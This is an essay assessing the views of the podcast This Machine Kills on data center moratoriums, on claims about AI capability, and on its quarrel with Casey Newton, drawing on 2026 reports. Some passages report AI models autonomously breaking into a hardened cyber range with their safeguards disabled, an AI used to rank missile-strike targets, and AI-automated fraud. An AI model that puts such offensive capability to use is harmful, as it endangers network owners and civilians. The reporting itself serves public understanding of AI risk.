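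This could happen through scarcity. If nobody may build a new data center, the companies that already own them face less competition and can charge more for computing. Google and Microsoft could cope with higher prices, but a university or a small start-up might not be able to pay them. Buck also worries about global justice. The host of Democratic Socialists of America's *DSA v Data Centers* summarizes this part of her case as a warning that construction will move elsewhere, including to other countries. According to Bread and Robots' *Are Data Center Moratoriums the Wrong Fight?*, Buck's alternative is to democratize technology through "pre-distributive" politics, which roughly means changing who owns and earns from AI rather than taxing the winners afterwards.

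The hosts replied in episode 455 that Buck's choice between pausing and governing is a false one. They are right about the national bill, because its pause would end once the rules were in place. They also said that left-wing critics of moratoriums treat refusal as illegitimate and concede more to corporations than they gain. That is less fair to Buck, who mostly objects to what a moratorium would lead to.

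In episode 456 they discussed why people oppose data centers and how officials and developers push projects through in secret. Commentators disagree about who the opponents are. Buck attributed the resistance to educated middle-class people, but admitted that nobody had studied the question rigorously. Aaron Regunberg of the advocacy group Public Citizen replied in Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) that working-class communities were leading it.

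The available data favors Regunberg. *Data Center Blocking Ain't Class Warfare* matched 1,479 operating, proposed or cancelled data centers with census data on their neighborhoods. Almost one in five projects in neighborhoods with below-median wealth met resistance, compared with fewer than one in 25 in the wealthiest quarter. The author calls the study non-rigorous and did it during two basketball games, with some initial code from Claude. It also measures the wealth of neighborhoods rather than of protesters, so a few well-off residents could be leading a campaign in a poor area. Still, the gap is large, and Buck had no data to support the opposite view.

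This Machine Kills episode 457 covered AI's physical effects, including plans for a huge gas plant to power a data center beside the Great Salt Lake in Utah. In episode 470, in August, the hosts cited more than 120 gigawatts of new gas-burning plants in development for data centers. Developers may never finish many of these plants, but even half would produce a lot of pollution, which would affect the people who live nearby.

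None of this answers the objection, which free-market critics also raise, that the data center will go somewhere else. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that demand for computing survives a local ban, so the building and its investment move to another town. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* agrees that projects move, citing one that met opposition in Memphis and went across the state line. It concludes that the moratorium should be national.

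A national pause would stop a developer from moving a project to another state, but not from moving it abroad. The Sanders bill also calls for restrictions on AI exports, which might make moving abroad harder if they covered chips. Otherwise, Buck's warning still applies to any country with cheap power and a weak government, and the descriptions of episodes 455, 456, 457 and 470 contain no reply to it.

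Regunberg's better argument is that a moratorium gives ordinary people leverage. He sees it as their only means of forcing the companies to accept democratic control, not as the final goal. Delay does cost a company money when its servers are aging in storage. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions. In the neighborhood study, 27% of efforts to resist a project were associated with a cancellation or suspension, although opponents may have picked projects that were already weak.

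Leverage is only useful if people know what to ask for. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier calls opposing data centers "just a starting point" and suggests taxing AI computing. Buck could probably support that. She and the hosts seem to disagree less about goals than about whether anyone can achieve them without first stopping construction.

Construction workers have more immediate reasons to oppose a pause. The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) attacks the city's one-year pause and cites a Brookings analysis of 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. Over five to six years, private employment rose by 4% to 5% and construction employment by 11%. Developers may have chosen counties that were likely to grow anyway, and most of the 2008–2024 period came before the AI boom. But these are real gains for the kind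 of worker the hosts want to defend, and the jobs are often unionized.

On the Democratic Socialists of America podcast, Gabe, a nurses' union representative who supports Oregon's moratorium campaign, said it would be "ridiculous" to tell building workers they have an obligation to refuse data center work. He would rather ask why the stable jobs are at data centers when Portland's roads are in terrible condition. That's a good question, but a moratorium doesn't fund road repairs. Unless a government does, the electricians and carpenters lose their data center wages with nothing to replace them.

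## How do they judge claims about what AI can do, and how have those judgments held up?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the hosts went well beyond Ongweso's 2023 complaint that AI fell short of its marketing. Sam Altman had promised something like a PhD-level expert in any subject. Users soon caught the model making basic mistakes, and so many missed its predecessor that OpenAI brought it back.

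In This Machine Kills episode 419, "The Launch of a Stillborn God", the hosts treated the launch of GPT-5 as evidence about the whole industry. According to the episode notes, they saw a "massive claims-reality gap" and argued that an overactive industry, driven by capital accumulation, was producing "normal" or "mid" technologies. Ongweso had used the "stillborn god" image in the title of a January essay about Las Vegas and AI delusions, so the launch confirmed something he already believed.

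Calling AI "normal" is different from calling it "mid," which is slang for mediocre. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had popularized the phrase "normal technology" that spring, comparing AI to technologies like electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades because owners had to rebuild their factories around it. Slow adoption is evidence that AI is normal in this sense, but showing that the models are mediocre requires evidence about their performance.

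The hosts also discussed AI's "productivity paradox", in which companies adopt a technology eagerly but output per hour hardly rises. Economists saw the same thing with computers in the 1980s, but American productivity picked up in the late 1990s. Such a paradox can mean that the technology is useless or that companies haven't learned to use it yet.

### Forecasts as politics

The hosts also ask what people can use their predictions about AI to demand. In episode 421, two weeks after the GPT-5 episode, they discussed a new $100 million fund for pro-AI political influence and sorted Silicon Valley's AI boosters into three kinds. Some believe in AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and treat any other view as an obstacle to innovation. Others want companies to focus on everyday commercial uses of the AI they already have. The rest see a power struggle between America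 and China. According to the notes, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, holds all three positions and writes op-eds for each.

Each position suits a different request to the government. Believers in AGI can ask it to hold off on regulation, people selling products can ask for help getting customers to adopt them, and people worried about China can ask for subsidies and military contracts. In episode 416, the hosts had argued that nobody can win an arms race with no defined finish line. Companies in such a race also have no obvious point at which to stop asking for help.

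Schmidt isn't necessarily contradicting himself. He could expect AGI eventually, want useful products in the meantime and worry about China throughout. A prediction can also be right even if it serves the person making it.

The hosts spent all of episode 453, in April 2026, on OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First*. The paper makes many proposals for an "Open Economy" and a "Resilient Society" during what OpenAI calls the "transition toward superintelligence". If OpenAI really expects to build machines much more capable than people, it is reasonable for the company to tell governments early and suggest how the public might share the gains and withstand the shocks, and critics would have a better complaint if it had said nothing.

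According to the notes for This Machine Kills, the hosts found "some moments of insidiously clever thinking" among boring ideas that presented existing things as exciting innovations. The notes don't identify the clever parts. The hosts' complaint that the ideas are old is weak, since unemployment insurance is old too and would be useful if AI put many people out of work. A better target for criticism is the premise that superintelligence is on its way and that OpenAI will help build it. Once a government accepts that premise, the company becomes a partner in planning for the future, and whether anyone should build superintelligence is no longer discussed.

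### "Prove it"

In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote an essay about his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, asking whether it could be conscious. The hosts responded in episode 458, "Seduced by the Slop Tsunami", arguing that people who call chatbots conscious have let themselves be seduced, are hedging their bets or are lying to support an industry they have a stake in. They said listeners should first say "Prove it", and should never give AI systems or their boosters the benefit of the doubt, or accept that the technology is inevitable or already does what its makers claim.

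The hosts had made a related complaint the previous September about literary writers who publish long personal essays on coming to terms with AI. In their view, readers learn about the writer's anxieties from these essays but very little about the software.

Nobody can currently meet the demand for proof of consciousness, whether for a chatbot or a crab, because scientists have no agreed test. A chatbot's own account of its feelings is poor evidence because it learned to write from people who have feelings. This is a good reason not to believe Dawkins's chatbot, but it doesn't show that the chatbot feels nothing.

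Some people hedge because of that uncertainty. The hosts call this a cyber version of Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and we give up little by believing. The comparison is a good objection to reorganizing society around a tiny chance that chatbots suffer, but a weaker objection to small precautions, which people also take for animals whose inner lives they can't verify.

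The claim that AI is inevitable is easier to dispute, because nobody can prove in advance that a society will accept a technology, and the hosts keep finding signs that it might not. In episode 482 (November 2026), they started from a slump in the Australian data center market and argued that even local resistance and financial doubts can make the industry a risky investment.

People can test claims about what AI can do. Someone other than the seller should set tasks the model hasn't seen, decide beforehand what counts as success, and report the failures and the cost. This kind of skepticism served the hosts well in February 2026, when they discussed Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents supposedly talked among themselves. They called it "performative puppetry". An article they linked reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site, so readers couldn't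 be sure that an agent had written a given post itself.

### Scams and missiles

The hosts are much less doubtful about what AI can do when it is used for harm. In episode 413, a few weeks before they called the technology "mid", they interviewed Alice Marwick of Data & Society about AI and fraud. The episode notes describe sophisticated scams that are now automated and cheaper than ever to run at scale. A mediocre writing tool may be enough for this, because a scammer who sends a million messages can profit even if nearly all of them fail.

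Episode 447 covered the dispute between Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon over contracts for AI weapons and surveillance. The companies and the officials argued about "red lines" and "lawful uses". The hosts thought the two sides mainly disagreed about what the technology could do at the time, not about whether anyone should build AI weapons. They warned listeners not to mistake Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a hero of the resistance.

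This is one of their sharpest observations about capability, at least for autonomous weapons. If a company refuses to let its model fire missiles because the model makes too many mistakes, its objection weakens as the model improves. Surveillance is different, because someone who objects to mass spying should object more as the software gets better at it.

A week later, in episode 448, the hosts discussed a *Washington Post* report that the US military was using Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System to quickly generate and rank targets for missile strikes in the war in Iran. The This Machine Kills notes call the article "breathless", but they don't dispute that the system was in use or say how good its targets were. An army can act on a long list of targets even if the list is inaccurate, and may kill more of the wrong people as a result.

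The hosts can think AI is both overrated and dangerous without contradicting themselves. But their position is weaker if they accept reports that AI works when the result is bad and ask for proof when it is good. For example, a model that can find a weakness in a computer network for a criminal can also find it for the people who have to fix it.

### What the models could do by late 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR, which tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures how long skilled people need to complete tasks, largely in software. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR put the current doubling time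 at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow about 18-fold in the fifteen months between episode 419 and the report.

In mathematics, AI results have met the demand for evidence. In a LessWrong analysis, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*). Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, has certified the proof, so readers don't have to rely on the company's claim.

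Then, on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. The institute had hardened this one and had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. These are not mediocre results, though a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

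In August 2025, the hosts had good reason to call GPT-5's launch a disappointment, but they also said that the industry was ultimately producing "mid" technology, and by the end of 2026 that was wrong. Two of these three results come from organizations that don't sell AI, and the mathematical proof can be checked without trusting whoever produced it.

The same models can still fail at things most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions of this kind for *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Because the researchers started from questions that some model had already got wrong, models would probably fail less often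 on a random sample of easy questions.

Small failure rates matter in long jobs. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time and never corrects itself, it will finish all ten without a mistake about 82% of the time. Agents do correct themselves, which is presumably one reason they can manage day-long tasks. But METR's measure requires a model to succeed only half the time, and a company that wants to hand over its payroll needs a much more reliable system.

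Strong results don't make every use of a model valuable. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark when the real goal is understanding. Their argument is close to the hosts' way of thinking about who a technology serves, and it doesn't depend on AI being bad at mathematics.

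### The quarrel with Casey Newton

Ongweso had argued about this with the technology journalist Casey Newton in December 2024. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. Outsiders who post about AI in newsletters and on social networks tend to think it is "fake and sucks", while people who work on it or study it tend to think it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second camp, citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year. He wrote that the skeptics were focused on what AI does worst while engineers were improving what it does best.

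His main example of a skeptic was Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor of psychology and neural science. Marcus had collected questions that stumped GPT-2 and GPT-3, but GPT-4 then answered them all correctly. He told Newton that new models often learn the exact examples that critics publish and "miss slight variations". *Humanity's First Exam* later tested something similar with repeated attempts and close variants. The drop to 86% suggests that Marcus had found a real weakness, though a much smaller one than he seemed to expect.

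Three days after Newton's essay, Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, called the division into two camps "at best useless" for understanding AI. He said it overlooks finances, harms and technical detail in favor of "press releases and product launches". He also said it defends generative AI by lumping it together with anything else that uses a lot of computing. This last criticism is fair. Newton had said that by "AI" he meant generative AI and language models, but his list of achievements included detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice, which isn't an obvious use for a chatbot.

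In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus quotes Ongweso asking what we could learn from the user numbers about why people use these products, or which workplaces are introducing them and why. Ongweso also asked what the quarter of a trillion dollars was buying. Newton had treated spending as a sign that the companies "have already seen something real", but for anyone who thinks investors are inflating a bubble, the high spending itself needs explaining.

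Other critics agreed with Ongweso. David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, recommended Ongweso's reply and wrote in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real but "the hype is manufactured". Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* complained that the industry cultivates its own critics while some outside skeptics' careers suffer because of their views.

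Newton was right about where the technology was going. Marcus had replied that recent gains looked "more incremental than exponential", citing a benchmark on which Google's new model scored 35.1 and the old one 34.3. Two years later, few people would describe the progress that way. Ongweso's argument didn't depend on a slowdown, so the later progress doesn't refute it. He asked who pays for AI and whom it harms, and he objected to the idea that an overrated system can't be dangerous. But eight months after rejecting the label "fake and sucks", he and Sadowski made an episode about a "mid" technology, which makes Newton's caricature look less unfair.

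Newton returned to the subject in October 2026, when he and Kevin Roose launched a podcast with the American public broadcaster NPR. In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) call their approach "AI realism" and place it between skeptics such as Marcus and accelerationists who want the government to push AI forward as fast as possible. They marvel at software that solves decades-old mathematical problems in an afternoon. They also concede that AI has "yet to deliver the miracles" that the heads of the leading AI companies promised, which amounts to a claims-reality gap.

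The new version is fairer to Marcus, since it describes skeptics as people who think language models have flaws that will keep them from superintelligence. The hosts of This Machine Kills still have no obvious place in it, because they would object to a superintelligence owned by OpenAI even if it worked perfectly. Newton and Roose also suggest that self-interest helps explain both extremes, but they don't apply this to themselves, though they are journalists who have just raised money for an AI podcast. They fully agree with episode 458 that "nothing is inevitable".

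### Since June 2026

*The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (Irish Times, February 2026) warned that "incurious scepticism" was not an adequate response to AI. The hosts have shown more interest in nearly everything around AI, from gas plants to the Pentagon's contracts, than in how well the newest models work.

They came closest to the subject in August, in episode 469 with Nikhil Suresh, who runs a software company and blogs about the industry. The episode notes describe an "AI mania" that has seized managers everywhere, and the conversation turned to what happens when reality catches up with the managers' delusions. Suresh and the hosts could be right about the managers even if the models are excellent. A hospital executive who has read about AI proving theorems may buy software that was never tested on the hospital's patients. The notes link to a report on a lawsuit alleging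 that the Mayo Clinic's use of AI was harming patient care. That is only an allegation, but AI's success at proving theorems doesn't refute it.

The descriptions of episodes 467 to 471 (July and August) and 481 to 485 (30 October to 27 November) don't mention the mathematical results or METR's measurements, though the hosts may have discussed them in passing. Episode 485 came out a week after METR's report, and its notes mainly cover the return of Nvidia's chief executive, with President Trump's help, and the fortunes that about 5,300 people had made from Anthropic's stock market debut.
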